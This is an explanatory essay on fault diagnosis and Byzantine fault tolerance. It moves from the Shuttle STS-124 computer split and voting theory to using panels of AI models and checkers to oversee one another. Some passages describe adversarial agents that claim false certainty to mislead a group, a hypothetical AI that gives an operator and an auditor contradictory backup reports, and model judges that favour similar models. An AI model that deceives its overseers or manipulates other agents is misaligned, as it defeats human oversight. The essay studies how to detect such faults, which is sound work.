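A disagreement among the computers of the Space Shuttle Discovery shows how fault isolation can go wrong. During the Shuttle's most critical phases of flight, four main computers ran identical software and a fifth ran a separate backup program. Units called multiplexer-demultiplexers sent sensor data to the computers over shared cables called data buses.

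The design assumed that identical computers that receive identical inputs and run identical instructions will produce identical outputs (Cox, 2007, *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs*). Cox, who worked for the Shuttle contractor United Space Alliance, also gives the rule for isolating errors. If several computers reported an error in incoming data, the software attributed it to the bus or the unit that sent the data. If only one computer reported it, the software attributed it to that computer, and two errors in a row forced the computer out of the group.

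On 13 May 2008, technicians were loading propellants into Discovery on the launch pad for mission STS-124. At 12:12 GMT, computer 4 received data from a unit called Flight Aft 2 (FA2) that did not match what the other three computers had received, and the group voted it out. Three seconds later, the same thing happened to computer 2, which changed the split from 3-1 to 2-1-1.

Engineers powered down computers 2 and 4 and then queried FA2's built-in test register. According to *STS-124*, Bergin's (2008) report for the news site NASASpaceflight.com, this query caused computer 3 to drop out as well. That left computer 1 alone. All four computers had disagreed with one another, although none was faulty.

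Bergin's reports from that week show that the incident stopped propellant loading, with the launch more than two weeks away. Some later accounts, including NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, say that it stopped a launch countdown.

The fault could have been in FA2, a computer or the data bus. Technicians could replace FA2 or a computer on the pad, but according to *ISS is GO for STS-124 pending Soyuz latest* (Bergin, 2008), a bus fault might have meant rolling the Shuttle back for repairs. The engineers suspected FA2, so they replaced it and repeated the tests. The early results convinced them that FA2 was faulty, although they did not yet know what was wrong with it. Discovery launched on schedule on 31 May.

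In this substitution test, the technicians replaced the unit, but they also powered down the vehicle and reconnected the cables, either of which can clear a fault for a while. The test alone therefore could not show that the unit was faulty. *STS-126* (Bergin, 2008) reports that the investigation of the removed unit, FA2, traced the failure to a diode in the part that connected it to the bus, and that microscope images showed the damage.

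The diode had a crack right across the path of the current. A gap between two conductors can act as a capacitor, so FA2 kept transmitting, but some bits in its messages were weaker than they should have been. A computer's ability to read a weak bit depended on the sensitivity of its receiver, which varies with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. NASA infers from the order of events that computer 4 had the least sensitive receiver. As the crack widened and the signal weakened, computer 2 stopped reading the bits too. NASA explains the last split in the same way, whereas Bergin attributes it to the engineers' query. Both could be right if the reply to the query also passed through the cracked diode.

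Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, one that shows different symptoms to different observers. It defeated the Shuttle's rule because the rule treated a computer as the source of any error that it alone reported. Goodloe and Pike (2010), in *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems*, think the designers probably assumed that a shared bus would deliver the same value to every computer. Requiring two errors in a row gave little protection because, by Driscoll's account, the bad messages came 25 times a second.

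The rule did not take timing into account. Two computers are very unlikely to break down independently within three seconds, and both had reported errors in data from the same unit. A rule that combined the error reports could have flagged FA2 as a possible cause before the second computer dropped out.

A similar split had occurred in a laboratory more than 25 years earlier, after a technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a Shuttle data bus. Signals reflected off the resistors and set up a standing wave, which is strong at some points along a cable and weak at others. Two computers were connected at strong points and two at weak ones, so they split 2-2, leaving no majority.

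NASA concludes from these cases that the fault-handling logic deserves more attention than the diode or the resistors, because it turned a small fault into disagreement across the system. It argues that four computers could have tolerated a fault like FA2's if the logic had been right. The Shuttle programme was less concerned, and a presentation that Bergin quotes called the response "nominal and per design". Both statements can be true, because software can correctly follow a flawed design.

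The programme also had reasons to keep flying. It had recorded only 17 failures of that type of diode, crews trained for such errors, and the backup program was available. But Driscoll thinks switching to the backup probably would not have helped. The low diode count also offers little reassurance, since the earlier split had a completely different cause. A similar problem later affected an Airbus A330. All three of its primary flight control computers shut down as it landed at Taipei in 2020, and it stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes the shutdown to a Byzantine fault.

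### Checking that both sides received the same data

Like Discovery's computers, an AI and its checker can both work properly and still disagree because they received different inputs. For example, an AI may review a scanned invoice as text that another program extracted from the image. If a smudged 8 becomes a 3 in the text, the AI will report that the total is wrong, while a person looking at the image will find that it is right. Or the software around the AI may pass on only the first part of a long log. The team should confirm that the AI and the checker received the same data before blaming either one.

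The team can do this by computing a hash of each input, a short code that changes if even one character does. For an AI, the team needs to hash the exact text or image that entered the model, rather than the file on the shared drive. FA2 sent a single signal, and the differences arose only when the computers received it, so a comparison at the sending end would have found nothing wrong. If the hashes differ, somebody still has to look at the difference, because the cause may be harmless, such as two systems marking the end of a line differently. Matching hashes don't show that the inputs were correct. The AI and the checker could have read identical copies of a damaged log, which is why the eight runs include a second copy from the source.

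Live data can also cause disagreement when two systems read it at different times. NASA describes a common device that takes the middle of three sensor readings and ignores any sensor whose reading is too far from it. Suppose the limit is 10, the outer sensors read 91 and 109, and the middle one wavers around 100. One device samples the middle sensor at 102 and ignores the low sensor, which is 11 away, while an identical device samples it at 98 and ignores the high one. They disagree about which sensor is bad, though no part has failed. An AI and a checker that query a busy database a second apart can disagree for the same reason, so both should work from one saved snapshot.

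Investigators can also change the system by examining it, as the engineers may have done when they queried FA2 and lost a third computer. When an AI is asked whether it is sure, the question and the doubt it implies become part of the context for its later answers. It is safer to save the original session first and ask each question in a separate copy.

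## Adding witnesses: how many are needed and what they can show

When swapping and comparing parts does not settle a dispute, a team can bring in witnesses, which are other systems or people who judge the disputed matter. Engineers worked out decades ago how many witnesses it takes to find a faulty machine among several. Their results depend on assumptions about how machines fail, some of which are doubtful for language models and people.

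### Two parties who accuse each other

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) is about computers whose parts test one another. Each test ends in a pass or a fail, and somebody uses the results to work out which parts are faulty. Similarly, an AI can test a checking program by giving it a file with a known error, and a person can test the AI with a log whose contents the person already knows.

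Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (1993), list four assumptions behind this model:

- every fault is permanent;
- a sound tester always reaches the right verdict;
- a faulty tester may report anything;
- at most *t* units are faulty, where *t* is a number that somebody chose beforehand.

Suppose an AI and a checker each report that the other is faulty, and at most one of them is. These reports are fully consistent with a fault in either one, because a faulty system may well accuse a sound one. HAL and the ship's test set had this kind of dispute in Clarke's novel, and having them test each other again could not have settled it.

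Adding the same number of witnesses to each side does not settle the disagreement either. Preparata and colleagues consider two groups of equal size, in which every unit passes the members of its own group and fails the members of the other. With three units in each group and up to three faulty, either group could be the faulty one. Adding a seventh unit to one group breaks the tie. The four units in that group all pass one another, so they are either all sound or all faulty, because a sound unit would fail a faulty one. At most three can be faulty, so all four must be sound. This conclusion depends on the limit of three, which is assumed. If four units could be faulty, the larger group might be the faulty one.

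### Three units in a ring

The smallest arrangement that can find one faulty unit has three units in a ring. The AI tests checker B, B tests checker C, and C tests the AI. If the AI fails B, then either B or the AI is faulty. Since at most one unit is faulty, C must be sound, and its verdict on the AI is correct. The faulty unit is therefore B if C passes the AI, and the AI if C fails it.

The same reasoning covers every combination of results:

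| AI's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on the AI | Faulty unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | none |
| fail | pass or fail | pass | B |
| pass | fail | pass or fail | C |
| pass or fail | pass | fail | the AI |
| fail | fail | fail | more than one |

Three failures cannot occur if at most one unit is faulty, so they show that an assumption was wrong. Other violations of the assumptions go unnoticed. Suppose the AI and C are both faulty. The AI wrongly fails B, B correctly fails C, and C wrongly passes the AI. According to the table, the faulty unit is B, which is actually the only sound one.

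Preparata and colleagues proved that locating up to *t* faulty units from one set of tests requires at least 2*t* + 1 units, each tested by at least *t* others. If a unit had fewer than *t* testers, all of them could be faulty, and nobody could tell whether the unit was faulty too.

Barborak and colleagues report a later proof that these two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other. If some do, the conditions may not be sufficient. For example, suppose at most two of five units are faulty. Two of the units are AI models that test each other, and their only other tester is the same human reviewer, so each model has the required two testers. If the remaining two units show that the reviewer is faulty and the models accuse each other, exactly one of the models is faulty, but neither has another tester who could show which. Two models that review each other's work therefore need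 more than one outside reviewer between them.

With an arbitrary arrangement of tests, it can also be hard to work out from the results which units are faulty. Finding the smallest set of faulty units that would explain the results is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and the smallest set is not always the correct one. The lack of a fast method hardly matters for a small panel, because a computer can try every combination of sound and faulty units. Ten units have only 1,024 combinations, but thirty have about a billion. Fast methods do exist for arrangements that meet the conditions for locating every fault.

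A team that can repair units as it goes needs fewer tests. Suppose five units in a ring each test the next, and at most two are faulty. If A passes B, B passes C, and C fails D, then D must be faulty. If D were sound, C would be faulty because it failed a sound unit, B because it passed C, and A because it passed B, which would make three faulty units. The team can replace D and run the tests again. For 14 units with up to six faulty, Preparata and colleagues give a design of this kind with 24 tests, whereas locating all the faults at once would take at least 84.

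### Majority voting

A simpler method is to put the disputed question to several witnesses and accept the majority's answer. Suppose three witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *R*, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability *R*³, and exactly two are right with probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*). The majority is therefore right with probability

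*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³.

| Each witness is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Voting helps only if each witness is right more than half the time. Below that, extra witnesses make the result worse. A witness with a good overall record can still be right less than half the time on the faults that cause disputes. If three reviewers each find only 40% of timing faults, a majority vote will reject a real one about 65% of the time.

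A panel doesn't have to use a simple majority. Suppose each of three witnesses detects 40% of subtle faults and raises false alarms on 5% of sound items:

| Panel reports a fault if | Subtle faults reported | False alarms on sound items |
|---|---|---|
| any witness reports one | 78.4% | 14.3% |
| at least two do | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| all three do | 6.4% | 0.01% |

None of these rules considers what the witnesses found, and a repeatable crash should outweigh any vote.

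Engineers can mask faults by running several copies of a computer and voting on their outputs. This keeps the system's output correct without identifying which copies are faulty, and it takes 2*t* + 1 copies to mask *t* faulty ones. Barborak and colleagues contrast masking with diagnosis, which identifies the faulty units. Masking uses a lot of hardware because all the copies do the same job. Once a diagnosis has cleared some units, each can do different work, but faulty units may produce wrong results before anyone tests them. A diagnosis also starts to go out of date as soon as it is complete, so an AI that passes every test one day could fail the next.

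An operator who only needs to know whether to shut down a pump can accept a sound majority's answer. Deciding whether to keep using the AI that raised the alarm requires diagnosing whether that AI is faulty. Losing a vote is a reason to suspect a witness, but a single lost vote does not show that the witness is faulty, especially when the question was difficult.

### The Byzantine generals

Counting votes is easy if one trusted person collects them. It is harder when several systems must act alike on the same report, because a faulty unit can send them different messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem about an army.

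Several generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends the others, the lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Any of the generals may be a traitor, including the commander. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's.

If one of three generals may be a traitor, they cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that loyal lieutenants act alike. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. Because the commander may be loyal, lieutenant 1 must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who received an order to retreat must retreat. If a traitorous commander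 sends them different orders, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats.

Four generals can solve the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions received. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each hold at least two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and relay their orders accurately, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same choice.

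Coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. To see why six generals cannot cope with two traitors, suppose they could. Three generals could then copy the method by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control two parts, which the method could handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

The number of messages grows quickly. Sending one order among four generals takes 9 messages, but with seven generals and two possible traitors it takes 156.

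Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. If the commander signs each order, a lieutenant cannot invent a different one. A commander who signs both an order to attack and an order to retreat is exposed as soon as the lieutenants compare them. The lieutenants can then follow a rule they agreed on in advance, such as to retreat. Three generals can now cope with one traitor, and larger groups can cope with any number. (The problem is trivial unless at least two generals are loyal.)

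If an AI tells an operator that a backup succeeded and tells an auditor that it failed, it could be caught in the same way. Tamper-evident logs extend this check to a whole history of reports. But two contradictory signed reports would not prove that the AI lied. The backup might have failed between the two reports, or the AI might have read an ambiguous log differently the second time.

Designers of safety-critical systems typically consider cryptographic methods, such as signatures, not enough to constrain faulty devices, according to *IGOR*, a paper by Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues on computers for spacecraft and aircraft.

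### Agreement does not make a report true

A solution to the generals' problem guarantees only that the sound units agree, not that what they agree on is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, in which case their method can only ensure that every processor uses the same one. If an AI misreads a gauge and tells every controller that a pump is failing, the controllers will agree on what the AI reported, but their agreement won't show whether the pump is failing.

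An example from Loveless and colleagues separates the two problems. Four computers read three sensors. Two working sensors send 5 and 7, while a faulty one sends 3 to one computer and 8 to the others. If each computer took the middle reading, one would use 5 and the rest 7. So the computers first exchange messages and agree that the faulty sensor's reading was 8. All the working computers then choose 7.

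The agreed reading of 8 is still wrong, but it does no harm because most of the sensors are sound, which keeps the middle reading within the range of the sound ones. Fewer than a third of the computers in such a system can be faulty if they are to agree, and fewer than half of the sensors can be faulty if the agreed reading is to be reasonable. For a group of AI models, adding sensors means getting more evidence about the pump itself, because ten models that discuss the same bad gauge reading are all relying on one sensor.

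The guarantee also holds whatever the cause of the fault. Loveless and colleagues list software errors, worn-out devices and charged particles among the causes of Byzantine faults, and a cracked diode caused the fault that split the Shuttle's computers before STS-124. The protocol therefore protects an operator who doesn't know whether a unit is broken or malicious, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish an honest error from deception.

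### Proposals to build AI systems this way

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI models on each important decision and acting only when enough of them agree. Tolerating *f* faulty models would take 3*f* + 1 of them, ideally with different designs, training data and hardware. The models would be isolated from one another except for the messages they exchange to reach a decision. A model that the others often outvoted could be restarted or replaced.

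The proposal includes no experiments, and its examples reveal some difficulties. In one, four of a car's five decision modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on. That is the right result if the four are correct, but braking for a bag is usually a much smaller mistake than hitting a person. deVadoss and Artzt later acknowledge that a vote can suppress a real problem that only one specialised module detects. Another example uses three copies of a chatbot, enough for a majority vote but too few, by their own formula, to tolerate one Byzantine fault.

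Several groups have since tested related ideas on language models. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to answers with higher confidence. They report that groups of seven agents could succeed with six faulty members, exceeding the classical limit of two.

That does not refute the limit, which applies to the worst possible behaviour by the faulty units. In one version of the method, each model stated its own confidence. In a test of that version on mathematics questions, with every agent able to communicate with every other, 70% of the agents' first answers were right, although only one agent in seven was supposed to be sound. The six "faulty" agents must therefore have been right at least 65% of the time. On safety questions, groups using the same version reached the right answer only 20 to 40% of the time.

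Another version estimated confidence from the models' internal activations, and it reached the right group answer every time, even though all six faulty agents started out wrong. But Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, and they picked those questions to separate strong models from weak ones. This version also requires access to the internals of every model, including the faulty ones.

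Stated confidence is easy to exploit, because a faulty agent can claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) with adversarial agents that always reported 100% confidence. They compared the confidence-weighted method with their own, in which each agent scores the answers it receives, discards some of those that score worse than its own, and revises its answer.

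In the test with the strongest model, four sound agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three adversarial ones answered questions from a mathematics competition. Before the discussion began, all four sound agents had answered every question correctly. After six rounds, the sound agents' majority answer was correct on 10% of the questions with the confidence-weighted method and on 93.3% with the new one. The new method limited the damage from talking to the adversaries, but an immediate vote would have scored 100%, since four is a majority of seven.

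Discussion was more useful in a test with weaker models. On 500 mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues' method raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42–44% to 55–60% and the strong agents' accuracy from 68% to 71–72%. The adversaries in these experiments only repeated a weak model's answers with false confidence. A more capable adversary might write wrong answers that the other agents would score highly.

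Language models can also fail to agree when none of them is faulty. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents could choose any agent's starting number and had no reason to prefer one over another. Valid agreement was reached within 50 rounds in 41.6% of the runs. The larger of the two models tested succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Telling the larger model that some agents might be malicious reduced its success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. In most failures, the agents never settled on a number. When malicious agents were added, they mainly prevented agreement instead of steering the group to a bad value.

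Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, got much better results in a similar game by adding an old, simple filter. If up to *f* agents may be faulty, the filter removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers before each sound agent sees the proposals. With 15 sound agents, this raised the rate of agreement to about 100%. Without the filter, the groups often failed even when the faulty agents were few enough for classical methods to guarantee agreement. That guarantee applies to agents that follow a suitable algorithm, and a language model given a general instruction to cooperate may not follow one.

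The adversaries in this game pushed towards the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the sound agents' range. Both studies also used models far smaller than today's leading ones, whose failure rates may differ. It still seems sensible to have ordinary software count the votes instead of asking models to negotiate.

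### Where the analogy is weak

The classical results depend on a limit on the number of faulty units, and nobody knows how many AI models in a group are faulty. Proponents can reply that they need only an upper limit, not the exact number. Anand and Pappas tested this by setting their filter for six faulty agents when there were none, two or four. With the filter, the groups agreed in all ten runs of each case, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively, without it.

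This is a good reply if the true number is below the limit, but it does not show that any particular limit is safe. A single flaw in the training data could affect every model at once, and the number of models does not determine how far they share errors. Aircraft engineers have had the same problem. In *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994), Lala and Harper report that computers designed to withstand Byzantine faults tolerated independent hardware faults so well that the main cause of failure had become common-mode failures, in which several parts fail from the same cause. deVadoss and Artzt recommend diverse models for this reason, but concede that a group with a shared flaw could consistently agree on a bad decision.

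Some researchers avoid the larger groups Byzantine protocols require by assuming that models make mistakes but do not act maliciously. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) classifies model errors as "crash faults" and uses 2*f* + 1 agents instead of 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* faulty ones. A crash fault normally means that a unit stops, whereas a mistaken model keeps giving wrong answers. The smaller group can still be enough if a trusted program collects the answers, because the *f* + 1 correct agents can outvote the *f* wrong ones. But if the dispute is about whether an AI is lying, assuming that no model is malicious presupposes the answer.

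Comparing answers in prose is also difficult because they rarely match word for word. Engineers had a similar problem with the F-16 fighter, whose four flight-control channels produced outputs that agreed only approximately. Lala and Harper describe the "considerable headaches" of setting a threshold that would catch real faults without raising false alarms.

To get around this, deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the answers to a fixed set of options, or having one model propose an answer for the others to accept or reject. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have some models write answers and others score them on five criteria, such as whether an answer contradicts known facts. They combine the scores with a geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to several criteria. This limits the damage a hostile minority of scorers can do.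 For example, if three honest scorers give an answer 15, 16 and 17 on one criterion and two hostile scorers give it 0, the median is 15, while the average is 9.6.

These methods shift the difficulty to whoever chooses the options or gives the scores. Suppose three models all report that a pump is failing, but one identifies the bearing as the cause, another the seal and the third the motor. A yes-or-no vote on whether the pump is failing would be unanimous, although no two models agree on what is wrong with it. The question put to the vote should therefore be as specific as the original report. Language models used as scorers can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and persist in its error.

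The assumption that a sound tester is always right is least realistic when the tester is a person. The reviewers in Recchia and colleagues' study were honest and had time to research each question, but they were wrong about a quarter of the time. Suppose that in the ring of three, the AI has failed B, and exactly one of them is faulty, with equal probability. C is a human checker who misses 30% of faults and passes 95% of sound units. If C passes the AI, then under the model B is certainly faulty, but there is actually a 24% chance (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95)) that the AI is the faulty one. If C fails the AI, the chance that the AI is faulty is 93%.

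Intermittent faults cause a similar problem. C may happen to test the AI when it is working properly, and the blame then falls on B.

One reply is to count any witness who makes a mistake as faulty on that question. Lee and colleagues do this by classing both erring and adversarial agents, which other agents cannot tell apart, as Byzantine. This preserves the assumption that sound testers are always right, but the limit on faulty witnesses must now cover ordinary mistakes too. Under the Byzantine limit, seven witnesses can tolerate two faulty ones. If each is independently wrong on a quarter of the questions, three or more will be wrong on 24% of them. Even a majority vote, which can tolerate three, would fail on 7%.

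The protocols also need four models and several rounds of messages to tolerate a single faulty model. deVadoss and Artzt accept this overhead for critical decisions and suggest voting methods that need less where speed matters. For most disputes about a bug or a pump, a repeatable test would take fewer resources than a panel and be more convincing.

The three schemes compare as follows, with signed messages shown separately:

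| Scheme | Units needed for *t* faulty ones | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual testing | at least 2*t* + 1, with at least *t* others testing each | faults are permanent; sound testers are always right; a trusted party interprets the results | names the faulty units |
| Majority voting | 2*t* + 1 | sound units give the same correct answer; a trusted party counts the votes | masks the fault; the outvoted units are only suspects |
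| Byzantine agreement, unsigned messages | 3*t* + 1 | messages arrive intact; receivers know who sent them and notice missing ones | masks the fault by keeping sound units in agreement; does not reliably name the culprit |
| Byzantine agreement, signed messages | *t* + 2 | as for unsigned messages, and nobody can forge a sound unit's signature | masks the fault in the same way; also names a sender who signs contradictory orders |

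## Finding out whether the witnesses are independent

A weakness that several witnesses share can undermine any of these schemes. The amount of harm depends on how strongly the witnesses' errors are correlated, which a team can estimate.

### What correlation does to a vote

To compare two witnesses, write 1 for each case that a witness gets wrong and 0 for each case that it gets right. The correlation φ between the two lists is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the witnesses always err on the same cases. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

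P(both err) = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two witnesses that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.5, they are both wrong in 5.5% of cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055). With this correlation, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time instead of 10%.

For a larger panel, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of independent votes:

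*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄),

where *k* is the number of witnesses and φ̄ is the average correlation across all pairs of them. Nine witnesses with an average correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel can be worth more than two, however large it is.

This number describes how much the average of the witnesses' errors varies. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it does so exactly only if the errors of all the witnesses have equal variance, which for right-or-wrong verdicts usually means equal error rates. It also does not determine how often a majority will be wrong, because that depends on how the errors are shared. In one simple model, all the witnesses give the same answer in a fraction φ of cases, perhaps because they rely on the same source, and judge independently in the rest. If each is wrong 10%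 of the time, the results are:

| Correlation | Two witnesses both wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong | Effective votes among nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 |

Witnesses can agree often without having correlated errors. Two independent witnesses who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, mostly because both are right.

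### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. They hoped that programmers working apart would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

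Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

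Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so the groups' separation had not prevented them.

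Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misstated what it did. The original paper had already tried to answer several likely objections. One was that students may make different mistakes from professionals, but the student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program with several of the shared faults. Another was that the acceptance test may seem short, but each of its 200 cases represented an unusual radar event, and realistic events of that kind are expensive to produce. Knight and Leveson accepted that programs of 327 to 1,004 lines could not represent a whole large system.

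They concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless. Their counts support both points. An average program failed on about 702 of the million tests. In an average group of three, at least two programs would have failed together on about 37, so a vote would have been roughly 19 times as reliable as a single program. If the failures had been independent, a vote would have failed on about one test in a million, making it more than 600 times as reliable as a single program.

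For the most critical systems, testing may not be able to show whether the witnesses are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure.

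The question has become practical again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

Physical sensors can share an error too, and in 2008 this contributed to the loss of an Airbus A320. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the flight on 27 November was to check the aircraft's systems before it was returned to its owner, Air New Zealand. The aircraft had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls.

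According to the accident report quoted in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), workers rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze while the aircraft was cruising. Both stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning because the sensors had stopped at almost the same time and value.

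The flight computers assumed that if one sensor differed from the other two, it was faulty, so they rejected the working sensor and relied on the two that had frozen. The crew then slowed the aircraft to test its automatic stall protection, which the frozen sensors had disabled. The pilots waited for it to act until the aircraft stalled at about 2,900 feet, and all seven people on board died.

The sensors were one of several causes. The crew had improvised the test at low altitude, although Airbus's manual for such flights specified 14,000 feet. The aircraft's automatic trim had also left the tail set to push the nose up, which made recovery harder.

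Some evidence did not depend on a vote among the three sensors. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two results differed enough to trigger a message for the crew to check the weight, but nobody noticed it.

*A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports another case in which a flight computer rejected data from an air data unit with a working sensor because it disagreed with two units whose sensors were frozen. This time the protection was active and pushed the nose down. It switched off only after the crew turned off one of the two units that agreed.

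### Shared errors among AI models

AI models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

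Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models could match more often than random choice would predict. Comparisons between models are more informative. Errors matched more often when two models came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture, but also when both models were more accurate, even after allowing for the other factors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Coming from different companies is therefore only weak evidence that two models are independent.

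Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy even between models from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

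Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this correlation arose because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A model that checks a similar AI's report may therefore approve a mistake it would have made itself.

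A yes-or-no dispute has only one wrong answer, so how often models err on the same cases matters more than whether they choose the same wrong answer. Kohli measured this for nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent models with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

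The answer key for this test was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But a second test with clearer right answers gave almost the same result, 1.99 effective votes. Kohli also estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, though this comparison somewhat favors people because human opinions also supplied the answer key.

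*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not always produce the correct answer.

Repeated answers from a single model are even less like separate witnesses. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports on 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected by putting difficult science and mathematics questions to models, 50 times for each question. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, but the correlation was weak, between 0.20 and 0.59. On 77% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those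 answers were wrong. Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so answers with high agreement were only slightly more likely to be right.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that the students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding reran 48 of the science questions with a fixed prompt and a recorded model version, and GPT-4.1 was again highly consistent but right only 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from the format, since the models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. A few of the answer keys may also have been wrong.

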